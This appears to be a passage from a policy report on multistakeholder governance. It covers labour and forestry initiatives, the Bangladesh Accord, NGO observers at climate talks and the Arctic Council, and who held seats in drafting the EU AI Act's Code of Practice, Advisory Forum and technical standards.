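Civil society groups hold the most seats slightly more often than companies do, so a shortage of seats cannot explain all the weaknesses. But these groups are usually large organisations from rich countries, and few claim to represent the workers or villagers concerned. Many of the people MSI Integrity interviewed knew little or nothing about the initiative that was supposed to protect them.

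Campaigners also need other members' consent to change anything. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which gets governments and companies to publish payments for oil, gas and minerals, civil society has five of the 21 board seats. A decision needs 13 votes, including at least a third of each group, so four of the five can block it. In practice the board expects consensus, so a single opponent can hold up a reform. The papers for a board meeting in 2018 averaged 326 pages, and civil society members had to read them on top of their ordinary jobs. They often spent their preparatory meetings working out how to respond to other groups' proposals and had little time for their own.

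MSI Integrity studied the same initiative's national groups in 15 countries. In seven of them, the government helped choose the civil society members who were meant to monitor it. In Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, members could receive up to $6,000 a year for attending meetings, several times the average income. The payments helped poorer groups take part, but they also made other campaigners doubt the members' independence.

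Audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi, weeks after the factory was certified under the standard of Social Accountability International, one of the 40 initiatives. MSI Integrity found that most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. None of the 20 whose monitoring rules it examined addressed all the main reasons workers might be afraid to talk to an auditor, such as reprisals.

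MSI Integrity concluded that the multistakeholder model had failed to protect human rights, though it could help companies and campaigners learn from each other and build trust. The organisation called for binding regulation and pointed to programmes that workers design and can legally enforce.

### Poor design or poor results?

The initiatives' replies were fairly conciliatory. The Ethical Trading Initiative welcomed the report and accepted many of its criticisms. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* objected to the "faulty premise" that such bodies are a permanent substitute for government regulation, and said the association had always campaigned for stronger labour laws. Even if it has, governments and shoppers can still treat membership as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem. MSI Integrity reviewed 23 national plans on business and human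 rights, and at least 16 of them referred to such initiatives.

Bennett Freeman made the fullest case for keeping the multistakeholder model, in a blog series that Harvard Law School's human rights clinic ran with MSI Integrity and in which most other contributors were critical. Freeman, who had helped to found or govern four of the initiatives, argued that their founders had wanted to supplement governments where they failed to act, as a first step towards law. He admitted several faults, including the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board, but thought the initiatives could correct them. Amelia Evans, MSI Integrity's director, replied on its behalf that three decades of experiments were enough. In her view, these bodies share power with companies when they ought to restrict corporate power.

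Neither side could say much about results. MSI Integrity acknowledged that an initiative might perform better or worse than its written rules suggest, and found that little is known about the effects on the people concerned. This lack of evidence undermines the initiatives' claims of success, but it also means that MSI Integrity's verdict of failure rests largely on how the initiatives are designed. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, pointed to more than 700 studies of such standards and similar schemes in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*. It claimed benefits for farmers' profits and tree cover, but conceded that standards alone could do only a limited amount for human rights.

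A well-designed complaints procedure may not be enough to hold a company to account. A University of Warwick briefing on six initiatives reports that their complaints procedures can bring significant benefits to workers and communities but perform very unevenly and have serious problems. Harrison (2023), an article from the same four-year project, found it prohibitively difficult to tell whether individual complainants had received an effective remedy. It also found that meeting the United Nations' criteria for a good complaints procedure did not seem to produce better outcomes. MSI Integrity had used those criteria to judge the procedures, so a low score is weaker evidence of failure than it appears.

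Outcomes are also hard to check from outside. *The value of complaints mechanisms in private labour regulation of GVCs* (Harrison, Parejo and Wielga, 2023) describes the Fair Labor Association's procedure as the only one whose results can be verified from the complainant's side.

### Three chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which began in 1993, certifies forests and the wood from them. Its more than 1,000 members, which include organisations and individuals, belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer countries (the "South").

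Under FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion needs two thirds of all votes cast and a majority in every chamber, not counting abstentions. If all the economic and environmental members support a motion, they have two thirds of the votes, but it still fails unless more than half of the social chamber agrees. Bare majorities in all three chambers are not enough either, because they add up to only a little over half of the total.

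The rule gives a veto even to groups with only a sixth of the total vote, such as the Southern members of the social chamber. If everyone votes and these members all oppose a motion, it can get at most half of the chamber's votes, so it fails. The Northern members of the economic chamber have the same power, and might use it to stop a costly new rule for logging companies. Outsiders at FSC are therefore much harder to outvote than worker directors on a German board, but they still can't tighten the standard without support from some of the companies.

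### What happens in certified forests

The most striking evidence comes from camera traps in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) paired seven certified logging concessions with seven similar uncertified ones nearby. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs at 474 locations, and recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions and forest elephants 2.5 times as often. The difference was large for animals heavier than 10 kg, which hunters prefer, and absent for smaller ones. The certified concessions also had fewer signs of hunting.

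Certification could plausibly explain the result, because certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers. But the study has no figures from before certification, so it can't rule out that companies with better-protected forests were more likely to seek a certificate. One certified company also refused to let the researchers in.

Studies disagree about whether certification reduces deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared villages in certified and ordinary logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, before and after certification. It estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification was also associated with less air pollution and fewer villages reporting respiratory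 infections, but with more gaps inside the remaining forest. Only four concessions had certificates, most of them since 2006, so the study covers few companies and a short period of certification.

After accounting for differences between certified and uncertified forests, Rana and Sills (2024) found that certification lowered the probability of deforestation in two Brazilian states. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) could not detect any effect in Mexico. Their paper, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, does not rule out that certification improved forest management in other ways.

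Comparisons between countries are even less conclusive. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (2025) found no significant association between the share of a country's forest that is certified and its forest loss, but national averages can hide local effects. A few months earlier, FSC had publicised another international study that found a benefit, especially in lower-middle-income countries. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the original concern was tropical deforestation.

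FSC probably does some good in some tropical forests, but none of these studies tests whether its voting rule is the reason, because they only compare forests with and without a certificate. To learn what the social and environmental chambers contribute, researchers would need to compare FSC forests with similar ones certified by a scheme that the timber industry controls.

### The Bangladesh Accord

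The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh gave outsiders an additional power. Brands and unions signed it in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the ILO. Each brand had to:

- accept independent inspections of its suppliers and the publication of the results
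- make its suppliers carry out repairs by a deadline, and stop buying from those that refused
- make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, for example by paying more or offering loans
- contribute up to $500,000 a year to the running costs, depending on how much it bought

If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. Zobaida Khan, a legal researcher who wrote about the Accord for MSI Integrity, called this a first for a cross-border multistakeholder labour agreement.

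The unions used the power twice. In 2016, they brought cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remain secret. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal rejected the brands' objections to hearing the cases, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each. The other settlement is confidential. The tribunal never issued a final ruling, so nobody knows how strictly arbitrators would have read the promise to make repairs affordable.

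Repairs were slow but extensive. The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories with some two million workers and found problems such as overloaded floors, missing fire doors and exits that could be locked. By the time the first agreement expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the problems found in the original inspections, and the figure later passed 90%.

### The Alliance as a comparison

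The companies in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had refused to sign the Accord, partly because they feared legal liability. Their programme inspected factories in much the same way but gave unions far less power.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Equal seats for brands and unions | Company representatives and outside experts |
| Could unions enforce a brand's promises? | Yes, through arbitration | No |
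| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of orders from all member brands | The same |
| Repairs completed, by its own count | About 85% in May 2018, later over 90% | 93% when it closed in December 2018 |

On these figures, union seats and arbitration did not produce a higher rate of repairs. But the comparison is not a fair test, because the Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories as the Accord. Several hundred factories also supplied members of both programmes, so the Accord's inspections and deadlines contributed to some of the Alliance's results. The Alliance's members also knew that campaigners would compare the two programmes, and they might have done less if the Accord had not existed.

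### Were workers better off?

Most studies of workers after Rana Plaza measure the combined effect of everything that changed, not the effect of the Accord alone. For example, the economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with workers in other industries and found that garment workers' conditions improved by 0.8 standard deviations, a large change. Boudreau's trial in Alliance factories doesn't measure the Accord's effect either, because it tested safety committees and not building repairs.

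The Accord may also have reduced employment in Bangladesh's garment industry. Robin Grier, Towhid Mahmood and Benjamin Powell used data from other countries to estimate how the industry would have grown without it. They concluded that by 2016 the industry had roughly a quarter to a third fewer factories and workers than it would otherwise have had. But the government also raised the industry's minimum wage by 77% in late 2013, which could account for part of the gap. If the Accord did reduce employment, the people who lost jobs or never got them were outsiders whom the unions in the Accord did not fully represent.

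Brands kept pressing suppliers on price as well. Khan's research in Bangladesh found that falling prices, together with higher wages and stricter safety rules, left factory managers less willing and less able to comply. The duty to make repairs affordable was supposed to prevent this, but it covered only safety work, not the prices brands paid for clothes.

### Seats, enforceable duties or buyers' pressure?

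Pressure from buyers probably explains most of the repairs, since it is the main thing the two programmes had in common. A factory owner who ignored an inspector could lose many customers at once. Ordinary initiatives seldom create such pressure, because a supplier that fails one brand's audit can often sell to another.

Enforceable duties mattered more for the brands than for the factories. Unions could use them against a brand that stopped pressing its suppliers or would not help pay, and at least one brand paid as a result. These duties may also have kept brands involved longer. The Alliance closed in 2018, while many Accord brands signed further agreements that year and in 2021 and 2023.

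Equal seats alone seem to matter least. The FSC's social and environmental chambers can block a weaker standard but can't make a timber company adopt a stronger one. Under the Accord, brands had already made specific promises that an arbitrator could enforce, so the unions did not need the brands' agreement each time they wanted action. The unions won those promises in the weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, when brands badly needed to show they were doing something. Unions would struggle to get the same terms without that pressure.

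### Factory owners get seats

Factory owners had no seats on the Accord's steering committee, even though they had to pay for much of the repair work and could lose their business if they refused. Many owners resented the Accord, and so did the government. After one owner went to court, Bangladeshi judges ordered the Accord to stop work in the country, and in 2019 it agreed to hand over its operations.

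The Ready-Made Garment (RMG) Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020. Its board has six seats each for brands, unions and factory owners, so the unions' share has fallen from half to a third. The brands still have legal duties under a separate contract with the unions, the International Accord, which now also covers Pakistan. The 2023 version runs for three years and renews automatically for another three.

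Unions can therefore still take a brand to arbitration, but they have less control over the inspections that would show whether its suppliers are safe. The factory owners had a fair claim to be heard, since they bear much of the cost, but the council inspects their own factories.

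## What can observers and advisers without a vote achieve?

Observers and advisers can change a decision by telling the voting members something they need to know, or by persuading one of them to adopt a proposal. There is less evidence that their presence stops members from making self-serving deals, and members can usually continue the discussion elsewhere. The unions in the Bangladesh Accord could vote and go to arbitration, but most outsiders in international bodies can do neither.

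### When observers have to leave the room

At the UN climate talks, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) can become an observer if it works on relevant matters and fewer than a third of the member states object. Its delegates can then attend the annual conference, known as a COP, read the official documents and watch the plenary sessions. Observers belong to nine groupings, such as business, trade unions, Indigenous peoples and youth, and each grouping may get a few minutes to speak. Observers cannot formally propose treaty text, so they usually draft a paragraph and look for a government willing to put it forward.

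The talks become more private as they get harder. Governments often start in a contact group. Observers may attend unless a third of the states present object, but the chair can close the group to them at any time. Disputed paragraphs then go to smaller informal consultations. Guidance from 2011 suggests opening at least the first and last of these meetings, so observers can be shut out of all the bargaining in between. When that happens, they wait in the corridor and rely on friendly delegates to tell them what happened.

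Other bodies give outsiders more than this without giving them a vote.

| Outsiders | What they can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observers at UN climate talks | Attend open sessions, speak briefly, and offer text through a government | All member states, by consensus |
| Permanent Participants in the Arctic Council | Sit with ministers, speak, and propose agenda items and projects | Eight Arctic states, by consensus |
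| Stakeholder groups of the EU's financial authorities | Comment on draft rules and ask for an investigation of a suspected breach of EU law | The authority's board of national supervisors |

### Indigenous organisations in the Arctic Council

The eight Arctic states created the Arctic Council in 1996 to cooperate on the environment and development. Six Indigenous organisations are Permanent Participants, representing the Inuit, Saami, Aleut, Athabaskan and Gwich'in peoples and the Indigenous peoples of northern Russia. The states must fully consult them before deciding anything. The legal scholars Timo Koivurova and Leena Heinämäki argued in 2006 that this right to be consulted comes close to a veto when all the organisations reject a proposal. But the states have no legal duty to follow the organisations' advice.

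A dispute over climate policy shows what consultation can achieve. In the early 2000s the Council commissioned a large scientific assessment of Arctic warming, and the US government resisted publishing policy recommendations alongside it. The Permanent Participants pressed for them, and Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who chaired the Inuit organisation, took the complaint to a US Senate committee. In November 2004 all eight states agreed on a policy document, though it set no new emissions targets. Some of the other governments had also wanted such a document, so the Indigenous organisations were not solely responsible for the agreement.

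Inuit representatives had already achieved some success as observers at the UN negotiations on persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that build up in the food chain. Researchers had found high levels of these chemicals in the breast milk of Inuit women, who lived far from the factories and farms that released them. Watt-Cloutier gave the negotiators a carving of an Inuit mother and child, and the chair kept it in view during later sessions. The 2001 treaty names Arctic Indigenous communities as particularly at risk. It would probably have banned much the same chemicals without the Inuit representatives, since governments had drawn up the initial list before the talks began.

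Shortages of money and staff limit what the Permanent Participants can do. The Council's six permanent working groups run dozens of projects, but some of the organisations have had only one or two people to cover all the Council's business. The Permanent Participants also get much of their funding from the governments they advise. They have set up their own fund to reduce this dependence, but it would need a large endowment to pay for regular attendance at every working group.

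A government can also put pressure on an organisation directly. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended the Russian Indigenous association, saying that its statutes broke the law. The other Arctic states and Permanent Participants called for its return, which helped to save its seat, and it resumed work the following year. But their protest did not preserve the association's independence. The association got a new president, a member of parliament from the ruling party, after a rival candidate withdrew, and in March 2022 it publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine.

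### Industry at the climate talks

Industry groups can get observer badges at climate talks on the same terms as environmental groups. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, had 92,934 people registered to attend in person, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out searched the provisional list for companies and associations with poor scores for their lobbying on climate policy. It reported finding 103, including 60 from the fossil fuel industry, in *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026). Their delegates had four kinds of badge.

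| How the delegates got in | Number |
|---|---|
| "Overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams | 222 |
| Badges from non-governmental organisations | 203 |
| Guests of the host country, Türkiye | 45 |
| Members of countries' official negotiating delegations | 31 |

These add up to 501 people, about 0.5% of those registered. Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026) reported a count for the previous year's conference in Brazil that linked one in every 25 people there to fossil fuels. The newer count covers only groups with bad lobbying records, so the difference does not show that industry stayed away in 2026.

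About 60% of the 501 came in through a government, so a ban on industry observers would miss most of them. The 31 on official delegations probably matter most, because their governments can take them into meetings that are closed to observers. Environmental groups use this route too. Carbon Brief notes that Brazil gives some of its national badges to NGOs, and lawyers from a London-based environmental group have advised small island states since the early 1990s.

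Kick Big Polluters Out wants a conflict-of-interest policy for the climate talks. The tobacco control treaty is a precedent, since it requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry, and its conferences do not admit the industry as an observer. Such a policy is harder to justify for climate talks because governments need to know whether a steelworks can switch fuels and what it would cost, and the company that owns it is likely to know more than anyone else. But the company can provide that information without joining a country's negotiating team.

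Counting accredited observers does not show who had influence. In a study of the talks that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the political scientist Michele Betsill found that environmental groups had raised issues and shifted the positions of some important governments, but she could not trace any of the final text to them.

### Does access bring influence?

Outsiders have much more access to international bodies than they once did. *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013), by the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and three colleagues, traced the change from 1950 to 2010. The bodies opened up partly to get expertise, local knowledge and reports on whether states were keeping their promises.

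*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) examined what outsiders gained from this by surveying a random sample of 900 organisations in 2011 and 2012. All were involved in the central bodies of the United Nations, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. The sample included business associations, trade unions and campaign groups. The 423 that completed the questionnaire rated their own impact from 1 to 10 and said how many opportunities they had to take part.

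Access was the most consistent predictor of influence. Organisations with many opportunities for access rated their own impact higher than similar ones with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the Environment Programme and 3.6 at the three regional bodies. Tallberg and colleagues explain this as an exchange in which organisations give officials information they cannot easily collect themselves, and in return get more access, which they use to present their case. At the UN, groups that very commonly supplied expertise or reported on the views of those affected rated their impact about 2.3 points higher than those that never did. No such effect appeared at the regional bodies, perhaps because groups there worked more on human rights and security, where governments are reluctant to give up control.

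Publicity campaigns did not seem to help, and at the regional bodies they were associated with slightly lower influence. A French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message was useless if it did not fit into the diplomatic process. Larger staffs did not help measurably either, but that result is doubtful because about half of the organisations that declined the UN telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part.

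A more basic weakness of the survey is that the same person reported both access and influence, and someone who feels listened to may overstate both. Tallberg and colleagues tested for some kinds of exaggeration and found, for instance, that groups that depended on membership fees did not rate themselves higher than others. But these checks can't show that access caused the influence, because officials may invite groups that are already influential.

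Nearly nine in ten of the organisations that replied already had official accreditation, so the comparison is mostly between accredited groups with many real opportunities and accredited groups with few. It is little guide to the value of accreditation alone. Even with that status, 55% of the UN groups in the main analysis rated their impact at 5 or below. This fits a 2007 study of European trade policy by Andreas Dür and Dirk De Bièvre, who found that NGOs had gained access to policymakers but had hardly changed the policy.

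### Who advises EU agencies?

The European Union has dozens of specialised agencies, whose work ranges from assessing chemicals to drafting rules for banks. *EU agencies' stakeholder bodies* (Busuioc and Jevnaker, 2022) examined the founding laws and internal documents of 34 agencies and found that 16 had a standing body of outside advisers. Legislators had required 11 of the 16 to have one, and the other five had set theirs up voluntarily.

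Legislators could use such bodies to control an agency by reserving seats for groups whose interests they wanted to protect. Those groups could then raise the alarm if the agency ignored the law's purpose. But the law fully specified who should sit on the body at only five of the 11 agencies. The others had some or complete freedom to choose their own advisers. The law required the aviation safety agency to include the full range of interested parties, but its management board created a body made up mostly of industry representatives and gave it a say on all aspects of the agency's rulemaking.

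Busuioc and Jevnaker think that balanced membership can also cause problems. An agency with many satisfied advisers can point to their support when parliament objects, which makes it harder for elected politicians to intervene. Their study covers rules and membership but not decisions, so it shows that bias is possible but doesn't measure how much there is.

The financial authorities are the best test of whether balanced seats are enough, because the law sets the mix of their advisers in detail. Each advisory group has 30 members, including representatives of business, consumers and employees and, at the time, at least five independent academics. Redert and Bursens (2024), in *Understanding bias better*, interviewed 13 members of the groups that advise the banking authority and the insurance and pensions authority. Most said that discussions aimed at consensus, and some said they had changed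 their minds after hearing the others. Members who still disagreed could add a minority opinion to the group's advice.

Business members nevertheless had more influence on the advice because they did more of the drafting. Unpaid members wrote the first versions in small working groups. Companies could lend their representatives lawyers and assistants, while consumer representatives had to limit themselves to a few subjects. The authorities paid non-business members' travel costs for full meetings but not for informal ones, so some felt they were missing important discussions. Only two of the 13 interviewees represented business, and companies might describe the meetings differently. But it is plausible that non-business members lacked money and staff, and paying for their time would be a simple remedy.

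There is some evidence that outside comments can prompt politicians to act. Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026), in *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, studied 217 proposals for financial rules from 2014 to 2019 that had gone through public consultations open to anyone. About 59 extra responses were associated with roughly 37% more European Parliament hearings involving the agency. Disagreement among respondents was also associated with more hearings.

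This may simply mean that important rules attract both comments and hearings. The number of comments also mattered more when they were favourable, which suggests that some politicians wanted to share the credit for a popular rule. Joosen and colleagues did not examine whether hearings changed the rules, so their study is evidence that outsiders can attract attention, but not that they get what they want.

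### Does being watched deter self-dealing?

The main argument for observers is that people behave better when someone is watching. Two governments that want to exempt their own industries from a treaty may hesitate to propose doing so in front of journalists and campaigners who will report it. Observers can have this effect without a vote, as long as they are free to talk about what they see.

Publicity seems to affect behaviour, though the evidence is thin. EU governments brought hundreds of fossil fuel lobbyists to the three climate conferences from 2023 to 2025, according to *EU governments at COP31* (Sabido, 2026), which was written for a campaign against the practice. After COP31 opened, *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reported a fall and credited the campaign. But *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable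 Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a count in which Italy's delegation went from 12 fossil fuel representatives to 50, so publicity evidently did not deter Italy.

Outside scrutiny can also make discussion less frank. In 1993 the committee that sets US interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage later found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. Negotiators who fear press coverage may likewise stick to prepared statements and save their real offers for private meetings.

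The main objection to relying on observers is displacement, where states make decisions without them in the room. The clearest examples come from high-stakes talks. In March 2010 Canada invited the foreign ministers of the five Arctic coastal states to a meeting near Ottawa, but not the other three Arctic states or the Indigenous organisations that are Permanent Participants in the Arctic Council. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, criticised Canada for leaving out people with legitimate interests. In March 2022 seven of the eight Arctic states suspended their work in the Council over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, reportedly without first consulting the Permanent Participants. The states may have had good reason to act quickly, but full consultation did not extend to the decision to stop meeting.

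Observers therefore seem most useful when members need outside information, or when a decision has to return to an open meeting while there is still time to change it. They also need someone with power who will respond to what they report, such as a friendly government or a parliament. When a few powerful parties can settle a matter among themselves, the evidence favours the objection.

At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the organisers cut the number of observers from many thousands to a few hundred by the last day, partly because the building was overcrowded. Leaders of about 25 countries worked on a short accord in private, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points among themselves. Several governments that had been left out withheld their consent, which no observer could do, so the full conference only took note of the accord. A year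 later, the conference in Cancún adopted much of its content anyway.

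## Who has been seated in AI rule-making so far?

Campaign groups, unions and academics have had places in most of the European bodies that work out the details of AI law, but usually without a vote on the final rules. AI companies have sat in the same bodies and have sometimes had a separate channel to the people writing the text. When companies or governments coordinate on AI among themselves, as in the Frontier Model Forum or the American scheme for testing models before release, outsiders generally have no seat.

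### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but states many of them broadly. For example, companies with the most advanced models must assess "systemic risks". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

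The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary in September 2024, and the Commission says more than 1,400 eventually took part. Participants included AI developers, other businesses, publishers, academics and campaigners. The experts published three drafts, discussed them in four working groups and received over 1,600 written submissions, but they, not the participants, decided what to change.

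Participants had to comment quickly on the third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It came out on 11 March 2025, and written comments were due by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people who praised the process as inclusive also thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out.

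In each round, developers of general-purpose models could attend workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) scheduled the first for 23 October 2024, before a first draft existed. Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it, and everyone else received only high-level minutes. By March 2025 the chairs were planning additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

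### Four provisions from draft to final text

The code shrank from 18 commitments in the third draft to 12 in the final version, but the experts merged some of them, so the number is a poor guide to the code's strength. What happened to particular provisions is more informative.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | At first a risk that companies had to assess, then an optional one in the third draft | Still off the compulsory list, but companies must consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights | Mostly the companies |
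| Training data collected by someone else | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector had respected publishers' refusals | No such duty | The companies |
| Pirate websites | Reasonable efforts to avoid collecting data from them | A plain duty to avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers | Publishers and artists |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with exceptions | Still required, with exceptions | Those who wanted independent checks |

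The legal argument for the change on discrimination was that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a small, old model can also reject job applicants unfairly. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was becoming optional. In a partial concession, the final text requires developers to look for such risks but allows them to conclude that their models pose none.

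Dropping the duty on training data was a clearer loss for outsiders. Under the third draft, an AI developer that bought a dataset would have had to make some effort to find out whether the programs that collected it had ignored instructions to stay off a website, such as a newspaper's. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five copyright measures in the final code. One of them covers such instructions, but only when the developer itself collects the data from the web.

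The published texts don't show whose comments prompted which change. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. The next draft was weaker on discrimination. That timing is consistent with company influence, but the legal argument could have persuaded the experts without any lobbying. Developers also did not get everything they wanted, since two provisions stayed the same or became stricter.

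### Did AI companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting of the AI Code of Practice with another campaign group, LobbyControl. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that they found technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". Fifteen US companies were among those invited to the developers' workshops. In their own online meetings, other participants could often do little more than vote questions up or down with emojis. A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received structural favours and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels".

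The reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements of developer-only workshops. A better defence is that the unequal treatment came from the law. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses "may support the process". Legislators had some reason for the distinction, since developers would have to follow the code and might be the only people who knew whether a proposed test was feasible. But developers could have supplied that information in a workshop also open to publishers and campaigners.

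Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that in the last weeks, when there was little time left to object, a few leading US companies had obtained private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at a think tank. Their article is an opinion piece and does not document the meetings, but if they are right, the thousand other participants were commenting on an outdated version.

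Nemitz and Oueslati also say that the companies had so much leverage because some EU officials judged the code's success by whether big technology companies signed it. A company could therefore threaten not to sign, which campaigners could not do. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

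The threat was limited because a company that did not sign the code had to find its own way to prove compliance. The Commission could also have made the code binding without any signatures, as Nemitz and Oueslati point out. A regulator willing to use such a power has less need to please the companies.

According to Euronews (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also alleged that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

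### Who discusses the code now?

Since the code took effect, the AI Office has met with a Signatory Taskforce, whose members come from the companies that signed, to discuss how to apply it. Publishers, unions and campaign groups cannot sign the code, so they have no seat, although hundreds of them commented on the drafts. The taskforce's fourth meeting covered the chapters on safety and copyright, according to the European Commission. Outsiders had argued hardest about these subjects.

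The taskforce cannot rewrite the code by itself. But the code leaves many questions open, such as what counts as a qualified outside tester, and people who regularly discuss them with the regulator can influence how it interprets the text. Kroet's report and the table above cover how the code was written. Much less is public about how it is applied, which may matter as much to a newspaper whose articles end up in training data.

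### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives outsiders their formal place on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national governments. The Commission chose 174 people and organisations from more than 700 applications and announced the forum's membership on 1 June 2026. The forum also has five permanent members: the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies, and Europe's three official standards organisations.

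Only 36 of the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the forum, says this falls short of the balance the Act requires. The figure is only a rough guide to who speaks for the public, because a trade association can be a non-profit, and an academic counted in another category may be an effective critic of the companies.

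The forum has limited powers. It writes opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. But a separate panel of 60 independent scientists, appointed on the same day, can alert the AI Office on its own initiative when it suspects that an advanced model poses a systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to consult the forum before it requests technical standards for AI, but the Commission made its main request in 2023 and revised it in 2025, before the forum existed.

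The forum also missed other opportunities because it started late. Nine months passed between the close of applications and the choice of members. In the first half of 2026 the EU was working on guidelines for high-risk AI and on amendments to the Act, and ECNL complains that neither had structured advice from outsiders. In April more than 35 organisations and researchers urged the AI Office to start the forum.

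It held its first meeting online on 19 June, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency. The members are supposed to elect co-chairs and adopt their own rules, but ECNL wrote on 7 July that both were still unsettled. The rules will determine how members vote and who sits in the smaller groups that prepare advice. The non-profits hold a fifth of the seats and cannot win a majority vote alone, so a right to attach a minority opinion could be worth more to them than a few extra members.

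### Who writes the technical standards?

Engineers make some of the most important choices under the AI Act. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks and use suitable data, but does not define how much bias is acceptable. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write detailed standards. Once the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

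A joint committee called JTC 21 does the work. It doesn't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
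| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the members counted. The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the true membership at more than 200. It may also overcount consultants, who, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work.

In January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority and called this natural for highly technical work. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two claims may be compatible, since a self-employed consultant could count as industry in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders cannot check,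 because the questionnaire results are on a platform that only participants can open.

### Seats without votes, and companies with several

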